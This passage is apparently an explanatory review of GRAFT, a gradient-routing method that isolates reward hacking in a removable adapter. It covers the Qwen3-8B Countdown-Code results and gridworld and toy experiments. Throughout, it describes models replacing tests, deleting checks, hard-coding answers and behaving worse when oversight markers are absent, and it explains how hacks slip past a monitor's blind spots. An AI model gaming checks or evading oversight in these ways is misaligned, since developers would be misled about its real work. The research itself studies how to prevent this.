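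A flagged hack adds 2 to $f$, because GRAFT doubles the removable part's gradient on flagged rollouts. An unflagged hack adds 1 to $r$ and 1 to $f$. Only the ratios matter, since real steps are far smaller. Without the doubling, a flagged hack would move the full model half as far as an unflagged one, so the full model would learn unflagged hacks faster. The monitor would then act as a reward signal, which is the reason Ward and colleagues give for the doubling.

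Let $q$ be the share of hacks that the monitor flags. By the time the full model's log-odds of hacking have risen by 6, bringing its hack rate to 95%, $r$ has risen by $3(1-q)$.

| Flagged share $q$ | Rise in $r$ | Hack rate after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 43% |

To keep the deployed hack rate below 10%, the monitor would have to flag about 73% of the hacks that the full model samples during training. A good score on a fixed test set doesn't guarantee this detection rate.

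The same arithmetic applies to the useful skill, but the result is worse for the developers. Both parts learn from honest solutions that the monitor does not flag. If training adds 2 to the log-odds of solving a puzzle and the parts share the gain equally, a solve rate of 60% rises to 92% in the full model but only to 80% after ablation. The kept part learns nothing from an honest solution that the monitor flags by mistake.

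One of Ward and colleagues' toy experiments roughly tests the dependence on $q$. In an addition task, the model earned extra reward for using filler words such as "indeed" and "actually", and the monitor flagged only answers containing "indeed". GRAFT removed the hacking. When Ward and colleagues swapped the flagged and unflagged words, the GRAFT-trained model hacked about 60% of the time. Before training, about four in five of the model's hacks contained "indeed", so after the swap the monitor probably missed most of them. In two similar tasks the swap mostly made no difference, which Ward and colleagues attribute to the monitor still catching a substantial fraction of the hacks.

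Elsewhere the additive model looks too pessimistic, since GRAFT often cut hacking significantly in the toy tasks even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the detectable hacks. Ward and colleagues propose three mechanisms that could explain this, which they call preempted exploration, inoculation and absorption.

### Preempted exploration

A full model that earns its reward through flagged hacks gains little extra reward from unflagged ones, which may be why undetected hacks did not emerge in Countdown-Code. Before reinforcement learning, they were not much rarer than the detectable hack. The model removed the check on the numbers in 1.6% of attempts and substituted an easier puzzle in 0.8%, compared with 2.0% for the detectable hack, replacing the test with a trivial one.

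Preemption limits how often the full model samples an unflagged hack, but not how much the kept part learns from each one. Suppose a group of 16 rollouts contains 12 flagged hacks, one unflagged hack and three failures. The unflagged hack's advantage is about 0.5 with the whole-group baseline and about 1.9 with GRAFT's baseline, because GRAFT leaves the flagged hacks out of the average.

Developers who watched only the full model could underestimate the leakage into the kept part. In the four-outcome example above, an average GRAFT update raises the kept part's score for the unflagged hack by 0.014 but the full model's total by only 0.010. The removable part's score falls by 0.004 because that part is learning to prefer the flagged hack. In Countdown-Code, at least, any such leak was small, as the undetectable hacks were no more common after ablation than before training.

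Preemption can't explain all of GRAFT's results. In some of the toy tasks, the full model kept sampling undetectable hacks throughout training, and GRAFT still worked. It also worked in an experiment with supervised training, where the data are fixed and the model doesn't explore.

### Inoculation

GRAFT computes the loss with both parts on, so if what the removable part learned from flagged hacks also makes the full model likely to produce unflagged hacks, training on an unflagged hack changes the kept part less. In the additive model, the slope of $\log p$ with respect to $r$ is $1-p$, where $p$ is now the full model's rate of unflagged hacks. When $p$ is 95%, training on an unflagged hack therefore changes $r$ about a twentieth as much as when $p$ is close to zero.

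In reinforcement learning, however, the removable part also makes the full model sample the hack more often. If every attempt is either an unflagged hack that earns 1 or a failure that earns 0, the expected update to $r$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$. Raising $p$ from 4.7% to 50% halves the effect of each hack, but the full model samples over ten times as many, so the expected update becomes about 5.5 times as large.

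The effect over a whole run depends on how strongly the removable part promotes the hack. Hold $f$ fixed and ask how much training it takes for $r$ to rise from 0 to 3, at which point the deployed subnetwork hacks half the time. The answer is

$$T = \int_0^3 \frac{dr}{p(1-p)}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(-3+r+f)}},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps times the learning rate.

| $f$ | Full model's hack rate at the start | Training until the deployed subnetwork hacks half the time |
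|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 26 |
| 1.5 | 18% | 15 |
| 3 | 50% | 26 |
| 6 | 95% | 389 |

Weak inoculation speeds up leakage, and at $f = 3$ the two effects cancel out. Only strong inoculation protects the kept part, slowing the leak by a factor of fifteen at $f = 6$. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces that factor to just under four but leaves the order of the rows unchanged.

Supervised training is more favourable. The hacks appear in the data at a fixed rate, so only the factor $1-p$ matters and any amount of inoculation helps. This makes it risky to carry supervised results over to reinforcement learning. The most direct evidence on inoculation in GRAFT is supervised: GRAFT did better than a method that trains an adapter on flagged hacks and then freezes it, from which Ward and colleagues conclude that inoculation by a fixed adapter is probably not the whole story. (Developers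 can also try to inoculate with a prompt that asks for the hack during training, although *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* reports stronger suppression from adapters.)

### Absorption

Inoculation shrinks an unflagged hack's update to both parts, whereas absorption shifts the update towards the removable part. Cloud and colleagues used "absorption" more broadly, and the reduced error they describe is close to what Ward and colleagues call inoculation.

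The split might be uneven because a gradient step strengthens a neuron more when its weights are already large. Suppose a neuron with input weight $u$ and output weight $v$ contributes $uv$ to the log-odds of a hack. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a small step raises $uv$ in proportion to $u^2 + v^2$. If flagged hacks have already brought a neuron in the removable part to $u = v = 1$, while a neuron in the kept part has $u = v = 0.1$, an unflagged hack raises the removable neuron's contribution 100 times as much as the kept neuron's. If the kept part took 1% of each unflagged update instead of half, the deployed hack rate at $q = 0.1$ would be about 5% instead of 43%.

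The best evidence for absorption comes from pretraining. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled and routed the rest to a removable part of the model. After that part was removed, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the kept part. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters.

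Shilov and colleagues also measured gradients relative to the size of the parameters and found that Spanish text mainly updated the removable part, even without masking. However, the kept part received updates of similar size from both languages. They suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage in an 800-million-parameter model. The researchers added a removable module for each of four specialist subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, and labelled only half of the training data. After ablation, the model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model is after 60% of its training. When they instead filtered out the labelled data, the resulting model matched an ordinary model after 85% of its training. They attribute the difference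 to absorption but have not tested this directly.

Labels in these two experiments were missing at random, whereas a monitor tends to miss particular kinds of hack. Absorption therefore has to generalize from the kinds the monitor catches to the kinds it misses. Cloud and colleagues found some generalization like this when they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a language model. Words such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" also became strongly associated with that dimension. If a hack the monitor misses has little in common with those it catches, neither inoculation nor absorption can be expected to help.

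Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory experiments on toy tasks, gradient sizes did not differ strongly between the two adapters, whereas Shilov and colleagues had found a strong separation. One plausible reason is that GRAFT starts from a model that can already hack. During pretraining, a network has to build the features for Spanish from scratch, and once they exist in one place it has little need to build them again. In GRAFT, the frozen base model already contains most of what a hack requires, so the kept part may only need to make an existing behaviour more likely.

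### Separate neurons or low-rank adapters

Most developers who fine-tune with adapters use LoRA, which adds a product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. GRAFT instead gives each part its own neurons. Ward and colleagues tried LoRA and found that it localized behaviour less well, although they report no figures.

They explain this with a limiting case. Let two adapters change the same matrix $W$, and let each be a free matrix instead of a product of thin ones. The network then uses $W + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$, and since the loss $L$ depends only on the sum,

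$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_2}$$

on every rollout, whatever the two adapters have already learned. Every unflagged hack therefore changes both adapters equally. This is the even split that the additive model assumes, and it leaves no room for absorption.

GRAFT's adapters avoid this because each computes its own hidden activations, and the gradient on a neuron's output weights is proportional to that neuron's activation. A removable neuron that responds to hacks can therefore receive a larger update than a kept neuron that doesn't. Real LoRA adapters have low rank, and their gradients also depend on their current values, so the limiting case doesn't prove they must localize badly. Ward and colleagues expect only a weaker version of the effect, which builds up over training and leaves the two adapters with similar representations.

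### Capabilities and dispositions

How well the deployed subnetwork performs without the removable part depends on what that part contained. Cloud and colleagues distinguish between a capability, the processing a network needs to do something at all, and a disposition, the processing that determines whether it does it. For an agent walking on a grid, recognizing a red tile and working out the path to it is a capability, while choosing that path over one to a blue tile is a disposition.

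Capabilities are hard to isolate during training because wanted and unwanted ones overlap. For example, a security researcher and a criminal hacker need many of the same skills. Cloud and colleagues expect dispositions to be easier to isolate but harder to remove cleanly. Reward hacking in Countdown-Code is mostly a disposition, since replacing a test takes only the ability to write Python, which the developers want to keep. Deleting the removable part can reduce the model's tendency to hack, but the model will still be able to do it.

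Removing a disposition is difficult because it causes a distribution shift inside the network. During training, the removable part may control the output in some situations and the kept part in others. After ablation, the kept part has to handle all of them, including situations where its output never mattered during training. A mild case appeared in Cloud and colleagues' grid experiment, where the agent was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. With the ghost-seeking part switched off, the agent almost never sought out the ghost, but it still walked into it when the ghost lay on the shortest path to the diamond.

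Ablation can also make the model worse in general. When Cloud and colleagues removed the neurons to which they had routed words about virology, the model's loss on ordinary web text rose by 1.94. After 32 steps of further training on web text and a little retraining on virology, the increase was 0.03. Shilov and colleagues instead prepare the model for ablation by switching off the removable part for some of the retained text throughout training, 25% of it in the bilingual experiment and 10% in a Wikipedia experiment. Anchor rollouts serve the same purpose in GRAFT.

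Further training after ablation is fairly safe when the developers have removed a capability. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed a model's knowledge of biology and then deliberately retrained the model on the subject. It took 350 steps to recover that knowledge, as many as a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. A model that had unlearned biology after ordinary training took only 50.

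A disposition has no such protection, because the ability behind it remains. In the additive model, a deployed subnetwork with $r$ near 0 starts in the same state as the first row of the inoculation table, so ordinary reinforcement learning on the same flawed reward would bring the hacking back as quickly as if GRAFT had never been used. Cloud and colleagues therefore suggest either releasing the ablated model without further training or training it only on data with high-quality labels.

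Anchor rollouts carry the same risk during training. The removable part is off in these rollouts, so an unflagged hack changes only the kept part, and neither inoculation nor absorption weakens the effect. Any hack reinforced this way becomes more common in later anchor rollouts, so the choice of anchor task matters a lot in reinforcement learning.

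## An 8-billion-parameter experiment with 6% of rollouts from the deployed part

The largest reinforcement learning experiment by Ward and colleagues gives the most direct evidence on whether the deployed subnetwork needs rollouts of its own. They trained the open-weight language model Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code and took the anchor rollouts from a different programming task that had no loophole. When they repeated the training without anchor rollouts, the results were almost the same.

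### One training step

Each adapter adds 64 neurons to each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, or 28.3 million trainable parameters, and the two adapters together are about 0.7% of the size of the network. An adapter computes

$$g(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\right),$$

where $W_{\text{up}}$ turns the layer's input $x$ into one activation per neuron, the gate scales each activation up or down (SiLU is a smooth switching function and $\odot$ multiplies neuron by neuron), and $W_{\text{down}}$ converts the result into a change to the layer's output. $W_{\text{down}}$ starts at zero, which is why neither adapter has any effect at first.

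Each training step then has six stages:

1. The full model attempts a batch of prompts from the target task, 16 times each. Call these rollouts $B_T$.
2. The deployed subnetwork attempts a few prompts from the anchor task. Call these $B_A$.
3. The monitor checks the target rollouts and splits them into a flagged set $B_F$ and an unflagged set $B_U$.
4. The algorithm computes an advantage for every rollout from its reward, which the monitor's verdict does not change on the target task.
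5. It computes the loss on target rollouts with both adapters on, and on anchor rollouts with the removable part off.
6. The optimizer updates the two adapters with two different gradients.

Let $\ell(\pi, S)$ be the GRPO loss summed over a set of rollouts $S$ under the configuration $\pi$, and $N$ the total number of rollouts. The two gradients are

$$\begin{aligned}
g_R &= \tfrac{1}{N}\,\nabla_{\theta_R}\left[\ell(\pi_{R+F}, B_U) + 0\cdot\ell(\pi_{R+F}, B_F) + \ell(\pi_R, B_A)\right], \\
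g_F &= \tfrac{1}{N}\,\nabla_{\theta_F}\left[\ell(\pi_{R+F}, B_U) + 2\cdot\ell(\pi_{R+F}, B_F)\right].
\end{aligned}$$

The coefficient 0 masks flagged rollouts for the kept part, and the coefficient 2 doubles their effect on the removable part. Anchor rollouts appear only in the first line because the removable part is off when the deployed subnetwork produces them. After the last step, the developers delete $\theta_F$ and keep $\pi_R$.

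### Baseline, doubling and step size

Masking alone would disrupt the kept part's training, so GRAFT changes ordinary GRPO in three places. The first is the unflagged-only baseline described earlier. Suppose a group of 16 rollouts contains eight flagged hacks, four honest solutions and four failures. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so ordinary GRPO gives each hack and each honest solution an advantage of +0.58, and each failure −1.73. The advantages average zero over the whole group, but they average −0.58 over the eight unflagged rollouts, which are the only ones the kept part trains on.

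With GRAFT's baseline, here 0.5, honest solutions get +1.15 and failures −1.15, which cancel. (GRAFT still divides by the standard deviation of the whole group.)

This correction has a cost. An unflagged rollout with no unflagged companions in its group is its own baseline, so its advantage is zero even if it is an honest solution. If the full model hacked detectably in 95% of its attempts, and the attempts were independent, only about 19% of groups would contain the two unflagged rollouts that the kept part needs to learn anything. At a hack rate of 38%, practically all of them would. (When the monitor flags an entire group, GRAFT goes back to the whole-group average, and only the removable part learns from the group.)

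Doubling the removable part's gradient on flagged rollouts makes up for masking the kept part's. Suppose nine out of ten rollouts are flagged, and each rollout contributes a gradient of 1 to a given parameter in either adapter. Without routing, the average gradient is 1 in each adapter, or 2 in total. Masking the flagged rollouts cuts the kept part's average to 0.1. If the removable part's average stayed at 1, the total would be 1.1, and the full model would learn the flagged behaviour at about half the normal speed. Doubling raises the removable part's average to $(1 + 9 \times 2)/10 = 1.9$, which restores the total to 2. The factor is exactly 2 only because the adapters are the same size.

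Adam, the optimizer that GRAFT builds on, would undo both coefficients. It divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so a parameter with consistently small gradients still takes full-sized steps. In the example, ordinary Adam would rescale both 0.1 and 1.9 to about 1. The kept part would then take full-sized steps on the strength of a tenth of the data, and the doubling would have no effect. GRAFT avoids this by estimating the usual size from the unrouted gradient $\bar g$, the one each adapter would have received if both coefficients were 1:

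$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,\bar g^{\,2}.$$

Here $m$ is a running average of the routed gradient, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly older values decay in the averages, and the step is proportional to $m/\sqrt{v}$. In the example, $\bar g$ is 1 for both adapters, so the steps keep their intended sizes of 0.1 and 1.9.

### What GRPO's probability ratio corrects

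None of these changes addresses the configuration mismatch. GRPO's loss contains a probability ratio that looks like an importance weight, but it has a different purpose. With the settings for the 8-billion-parameter model, the loss on a rollout of $T$ tokens with advantage $\hat A$ is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\left(u_t \hat A,\; \mathrm{clip}(u_t,\,0.8,\,1.28)\,\hat A\right), \qquad u_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

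where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the policy that sampled the rollout. Ward and colleagues make four updates from each batch, and the ratio $u_t$ adjusts for the drift between them. The clipping removes any incentive to make a good token more than 28% likelier than it was, or a bad one more than 20% less likely, within one batch.

The ratio $u_t$ always compares a configuration with itself at sampling time, never $\pi_R$ with $\pi_{R+F}$. Suppose the full model samples a token that it gives a probability of 90% and the deployed subnetwork gives 1%. At the first update, $u_t$ is 1 because the full model has not changed since it sampled the token.

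The anchor rollouts are therefore GRAFT's only direct remedy for the mismatch. They make up 6% of the batch but a slightly larger share of the rollouts that train the kept part, about 9% when the monitor flags 38% of the target rollouts.

### The Countdown-Code set-up

Every prompt allows the three hacks described earlier: replacing the test, deleting the check on the numbers and substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor flags only the first.

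Ward and colleagues gave their monitor this blind spot on purpose, to stand in for the systematic errors of monitors on harder tasks. In the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, who designed the task, all hacking involves tampering with a file, so comparing the returned files with the originals catches every hack. With that detector, penalties brought hacking below 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model while honest performance kept improving. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a summary of Ward and colleagues' work, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments as limited to small models and simple monitors.

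Khalifa and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B did not learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone. After supervised training on examples that included a few cheats, its hack rate during reinforcement learning peaked at 80 to 90%. Ward and colleagues repeated this supervised training so that the model would discover hacks more consistently across runs. The resulting model, which hacked in 4.7% of attempts, is the "base model" in the results below.

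Each batch contained 1,024 target rollouts, 16 for each of 64 Countdown puzzles, and 64 anchor rollouts, 16 for each of four anchor problems. Each of the four updates used 16 puzzles and one anchor problem. The anchor problems were medium and hard exercises from LeetCode, a site for practising programming interviews, in an environment where the model could not tamper with the tests. If all 16 attempts at an update's anchor problem earned the same reward, their advantages were zero and that update had no anchor signal.

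Ward and colleagues trained for 200 steps. They measured the hack rate on prompts where hacking is possible, and the clean solve rate on a version of the puzzle without the two files, where only a correct expression counts. They ran GRAFT with eight random seeds and each of the main baselines with three.

They also tuned the learning rate separately for most methods, using only the flawed reward and the rate of flagged hacks, both of which real developers could observe. GRAFT's learning rate was $1.67 \times 10^{-4}$, a third of the rate for ordinary training and for the reward penalty. A lower learning rate can reduce hacking by itself because the model changes less. The fairest control is therefore GRAFT without routing, which used the same low rate.

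### Hacking before and after ablation

Under ordinary GRPO on the flawed reward, the model ended up replacing the test in most of its attempts. Two of the three runs collapsed, and the average clean solve rate fell far below the base model's.

As described earlier, the reward penalty shifted the model to deleting the check on the numbers, which it did in about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. To see which run a developer would have released, Ward and colleagues ranked the runs by flawed reward minus twice the rate of flagged hacks. Excluding GRAFT, the top-ranked run used the reward penalty and hacked in 28% of its attempts.

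GRAFT's full model replaced the test in up to 38% of its attempts by the end of training. Deleting the removable part brought hacking of all kinds close to zero. The deployed subnetwork matched the best baselines, with a clean solve rate about 16 percentage points above the base model's. Ward and colleagues also ran the network with only the removable part switched on, and concluded that the hacking was located entirely in that part.

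In the control without routing, both adapters learned from every rollout, and Ward and colleagues deleted one at the end as usual. The resulting model solved as many puzzles as GRAFT's but still hacked in about 22% of attempts. Nearly all of the difference in hacking must therefore come from how the monitor's verdicts directed the gradients, rather than from deletion alone.

The experiment is a weaker test of whether GRAFT contains hacks that the monitor misses, because the full model rarely produced such hacks. Inoculation and absorption may therefore not have affected the outcome.

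### With and without anchor rollouts

The comparison between GRAFT with and without anchors is the most directly relevant to the configuration mismatch. The figures are averages over seeds, with standard errors.

| | Task performance (%) | Hack rate (%) | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.2 | 4.7 | – |
| GRAFT without anchors | 77.8 ± 0.5 | 0.4 ± 0.4 | 3 |
| GRAFT with anchors | 79.2 ± 1.0 | 1.6 ± 0.4 | 8 |

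(The gain with anchors is 19 points here, somewhat larger than the 16 points that Ward and colleagues give for the clean solve rate.)

Without anchors, the deployed subnetwork generated no training rollouts, and no term in the loss used its own output probabilities. It still gained 17.6 of the 19 points. Anchors added 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to +4. The hack rate was 1.2 points higher with anchors, with an interval of about 0 to 2.6. Chance could explain either difference. The average hack rate of 0.4% without anchors comes from only three runs, so probably two runs hardly hacked and the third hacked in about 1% of attempts. Ward and colleagues report no significant difference.

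So the deployed subnetwork can learn a lot from rollouts it did not produce. This is consistent with the earlier theory as long as the two models' gradients point in roughly the same direction, which they evidently did for most of the training.

The mismatch was also fairly mild. Suppose that, at the end of training, the full model hacked in 38% of attempts and the deployed subnetwork in 1.6%, and that the two otherwise behaved alike. Applying the earlier formula to these two outcomes gives

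$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = \frac{0.016^2}{0.38} + \frac{0.984^2}{0.62} \approx 1.56,$$

for an effective sample size of 64%. GRAFT does not use these weights, but they are a rough gauge of how far apart the two policies had moved. If the full model had hacked in 95% of its attempts, the figure would have been about 5%. (Differences in individual tokens would lower both figures.) Since more than half of the full model's rollouts were not flagged hacks, the kept part always had something to learn from.

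The anchors were not a strong test of on-policy data either, because they came from LeetCode and gave the deployed subnetwork no practice of its own at Countdown. In this comparison, a small amount of on-policy practice at a different programming task made little difference to Countdown performance. The same number of on-policy rollouts on clean Countdown puzzles might have helped more.

The run was also short, at 200 steps, and the problem should grow as the removable part learns. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which shrinks the updates towards the end, so a good result at step 200 doesn't show that the full model and the deployed part would have stayed close if training had continued without that decay. Ward and colleagues suspect that longer training would make anchors critical for keeping the deployed part's output coherent. They suspect this because removing anchors did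 serious damage in some of their toy tasks, which ran for 500 to 2,000 steps on a much smaller model.

The 8-billion-parameter result is closer to how Cloud, one of GRAFT's researchers, described the earlier gradient routing work in an online discussion. Cloud called that work's brief training after ablation a "light-touch correction" for the disruption that ablation causes inside the network. Ablation seems to have caused little disruption in the Countdown-Code runs.

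### Training on the anchor task alone

Ward and colleagues also trained a model on only on-policy data, all from the LeetCode anchor task. It did not learn to hack, but it barely improved at Countdown. For this skill, practicing Countdown itself mattered more than having the deployed part generate the rollouts.

The results differ on other coding tasks. Khalifa and colleagues had already shown that hacking learned on Countdown-Code can spread to HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. Among Qwen3-8B's HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% after supervised training to 17% after reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues therefore tested their models on HumanEval and on a version of LeetCode in which the model could edit the tests. Task performance is the share of problems solved on HumanEval and the average share of hidden tests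 passed on LeetCode. Each hack rate is the sum of the rates for several kinds of cheating that Ward and colleagues report separately.

| | HumanEval: performance (%) | HumanEval: hacks (%) | LeetCode: performance (%) | LeetCode: hacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.5 | 1.4 | 28.7 | 11.5 |
| No intervention | 44.6 | 29.2 | 19.5 | 62.9 |
| Reward penalty | 70.7 | 7.4 | 25.5 | 39.3 |
| GRAFT without routing | 72.5 | 3.0 | 29.0 | 24.5 |
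| GRAFT, before ablation | 67.0 | 8.7 | 27.2 | 39.6 |
| GRAFT, after ablation | 68.9 | 1.2 | 31.3 | 9.9 |
| Anchor task only | 75.1 | 0.7 | 46.4 | 8.8 |

Training on the anchor task alone beat GRAFT on every measure in the table. The LeetCode result is unsurprising, since the anchor-only model trained entirely on LeetCode problems, while they made up only 6% of the rollouts for GRAFT's model. HumanEval is the fairer comparison because neither model trained on it, and the anchor-only model still scored 6 points higher, about four times the standard error of the difference.

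A developer who mainly wants a model that is better at programming in general would therefore have done better with clean problems and no removable part. GRAFT is useful when a skill can only be practised in an environment with a loophole. Countdown stands in for such a skill here, but only because the experiment was designed that way. A clean version of the puzzle exists, and Ward and colleagues used it for evaluation.

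The table also shows that the hacking in the removable part extended beyond the training task. Before ablation, the full model hard-coded the expected answers in about 31% of its LeetCode attempts, compared with 9% for the base model. After ablation, the rate was 8%. The model could not have practised this hack on Countdown-Code, where each prompt is a single puzzle with no held-out tests. Every other model trained on Countdown-Code, including those trained with a penalty, hacked more than the base model on both tasks.

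Deleting the removable part did not lower performance on either task, but it did with some other prompts. Ward and colleagues also tried five prompt formats that differed more from the training prompts. In one, which showed the LeetCode tests but did not allow edits, the full model still hard-coded answers in about 41% of attempts. In the other four, the full model hacked about as rarely as the base model, and deleting the removable part lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points. This suggests that some of the useful skill was in the removable part, as one would expect when both parts learn from every unflagged rollout.

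### When only half the prompts have a loophole

Ward and colleagues repeated the experiment with a loophole in only half of the prompts. The other prompts told the model that the test was read-only and that only its expression would count, and the reward function enforced this. Under these conditions all the methods reached roughly the same clean solve rate, including ordinary training with no protection against hacking.

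The likely reason is that a model that hacks at every opportunity still has to solve the other half of the puzzles honestly, so training continues to reinforce honest solutions. Part of GRAFT's advantage in the main experiment therefore came from the hack being available on every prompt, which meant hacking could replace practice of the skill the developers wanted.

The strongest competitor was inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction requesting or permitting the hack during training and drops it afterwards. One candidate prompt told the model to rewrite the test so that it always returned True. In the main experiment, inoculation prompting reduced hacking without eliminating it and solved fewer puzzles than GRAFT. With half the prompts clean, it matched GRAFT on hacking and task performance, even though Ward and colleagues had not tuned its learning rate separately. It needs no extra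 parameters, and it needs no monitor verdicts during training. Ward and colleagues used the monitor only beforehand, to choose which prompts to try.

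## Small experiments that change the mix of rollouts

Removing the anchor rollouts made little difference on Countdown-Code, but that was one comparison on one task. Researchers have varied the training mix more freely in small experiments, some of which take only an hour or two to run. In some of these experiments, the mix determined whether the deployed part could do its task at all.

### A gridworld with two experts

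The oldest of these experiments uses a five-by-five grid, on which Cloud and colleagues first tried gradient routing in reinforcement learning. The agent starts on a random square, and the episode ends when it reaches a diamond or a ghost, or after 32 steps. The researchers want it to reach the diamond. Each of these two squares is under oversight with probability $p$. If the agent ends on a square without oversight, the reward is the same whether it reached the diamond or the ghost. The agent's input includes the oversight markers, so it can learn to behave differently when a square is not under oversight. Cloud and colleagues point out that no reward function leads to the wanted behaviour here, because any reward for reaching a diamond without oversight also goes to reaching a ghost without oversight.

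They therefore gave the agent the same reward for either square and used the labels only for routing. The policy's first layer mixes the outputs of two small networks, or experts:

$$h(s) = \Gamma(s)\,E_D(s) + (1-\Gamma(s))\,E_G(s),$$

where $s$ is the state of the grid and the gate $\Gamma(s)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that a third network computes. When an episode ends at an observed diamond, the policy gradient changes the diamond expert $E_D$ but not the ghost expert $E_G$. An observed ghost has the opposite effect, and unobserved episodes update everything. After training, the researchers set $\Gamma$ to 1 everywhere, which removes the ghost expert.

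As in GRAFT, both parts generate the rollouts and only one stays. An extra loss on the gate keeps the mismatch smaller, though. After each observed episode, it pushes $\Gamma$ towards 1 if the agent reached the diamond and towards 0 if it reached the ghost. Setting $\Gamma$ to 1 changes the mixed output by

$$(1-\Gamma(s))\,\left(E_D(s) - E_G(s)\right),$$

which is close to zero wherever the gate already favours the diamond expert. In those states, the policy that samples the rollouts is nearly the same as the one that remains. Removing the ghost expert mostly changes the states in which the agent was heading for the ghost.

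The gate also partly routes gradients in unobserved episodes, because it scales the gradient that reaches each expert. If the ghost expert has a weight of 0.9 on the way to an unobserved ghost, the gradient to the diamond expert shrinks to a tenth. GRAFT doesn't do this, because both of its adapters run at full strength on every input.

Cloud and colleagues compared the diamond expert with two ordinary policies. The first trained on every episode, with a penalty for observed ghosts and a reward for reaching anything else. It learned to avoid observed ghosts but went to an unobserved ghost every time the ghost was closer than the diamond. The second trained only on episodes with a known outcome. Below about 40% oversight, it never learned the best route, however long it trained, because the agent's choices determined which episodes stayed in the data.

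With 1% oversight, the diamond expert beat both other policies. With 5%, it did about as well as they did with six times as much oversight. Another policy could see every outcome but learned from only a random subset of episodes, and the share of episodes matched the oversight level. At 10% oversight, this policy needed three to four times as many training steps to match the diamond expert's performance. It eventually overtook the diamond expert, which still walked into ghosts on its way to a diamond.

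Two further runs tested whether the method needs both routing and the gate. Without routing, the experts did not specialize reliably. With routing but a gate fixed at 0.5, they specialized early in training, but on average this specialization then faded. The fixed-gate run resembles GRAFT more closely, because both experts always contribute and ablation always removes half of the mixture. However, its experts started from random weights, whereas GRAFT's adapters sit on a frozen pretrained model, so specialization might not fade in GRAFT.

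### Early stopping as a baseline

*Interpreting Gradient Routing's Scalable Oversight Experiment*, an April 2026 LessWrong post, reran the experiment and questioned how much gradient routing had contributed. It found that the policy trained on all episodes with a penalty does well at first and gets worse only later, once it learns to exploit the missing oversight. The post therefore held out some of the supervised episodes, periodically tested the policy on them, and kept the version with the highest score. With this change, the policy roughly matched the diamond expert across oversight levels. At 1% oversight, over eight runs each, it did slightly worse, because even its best version fell short of the diamond expert's best.

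Cloud and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly. The criticism weakens the case that this task needs gradient routing, but not the finding that routing separated the two behaviours. Early stopping also requires held-out episodes that represent the conditions the agent will meet later. An agent that behaves well whenever it sees an oversight marker would pass every held-out test that shows the marker, even if it behaves badly without it.

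Developers with an unreliable monitor couldn't use its verdicts to decide when to stop, because the monitor would miss the same hacks in the held-out rollouts as in the training rollouts. They would need some complete labels from another source, such as careful human review.

### Six toy tasks

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on six toy tasks with SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters. Each task has an intended behaviour, a hack that earns extra reward, and a form of the hack that the monitor never flags.

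| Task | Intended behaviour | Hack | The monitor misses | Hacks before training (%) | Of these, undetectable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat_extra | Copy a phrase once | Copy it several times | Copies with words in between | 0.3 | 67 |
| addition | Add two three-digit numbers | Use filler words | Answers without "indeed" | 14.7 | 19 |
| sort | Sort a list of numbers | Return the list unsorted | Copies with commas or other additions | 4.7 | 70 |
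| object_qa | Answer a question about an object | Use filler words | Answers with only "indeed" | 8.0 | 80 |
| cities_qa | Answer a question about a city | Use filler words | Answers without "indeed" | 3.7 | 41 |
| persona_qa | Answer a boss or a student | Use flattering words | Answers without "beautiful" | 3.0 | 67 |

In each task, half of the prompts give no extra reward for the hack, and the model can learn to recognize them. In object_qa, for example, questions about an object's colour have the loophole, but questions about its category or size do not. The full model therefore still has an incentive to practise the real task. Ward and colleagues chose the hacks and blind spots so that ordinary training would produce detectable hacking and a penalty would produce undetectable hacking. They did not adjust these choices to suit GRAFT, but because they chose them to make the penalty fail,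 the tasks cannot show how often penalties fail in practice.

They couldn't find a separate anchor task that was different enough from the original and still taught this small model something useful, so they took the anchor rollouts from the same task, with the removable part off and a penalty of 2 for every flagged answer. Each batch contained 512 rollouts from the full model and 128 from the deployed subnetwork, in groups of 32 per prompt. Anchors made up 20% of the batch, compared with 6% in the 8-billion-parameter experiment, and an even larger share of the rollouts that trained the kept part. If the full model hacks detectably on every prompt with a loophole, 256 of its rollouts are excluded from the kept part's update, and anchors make up a third of the remaining 384.

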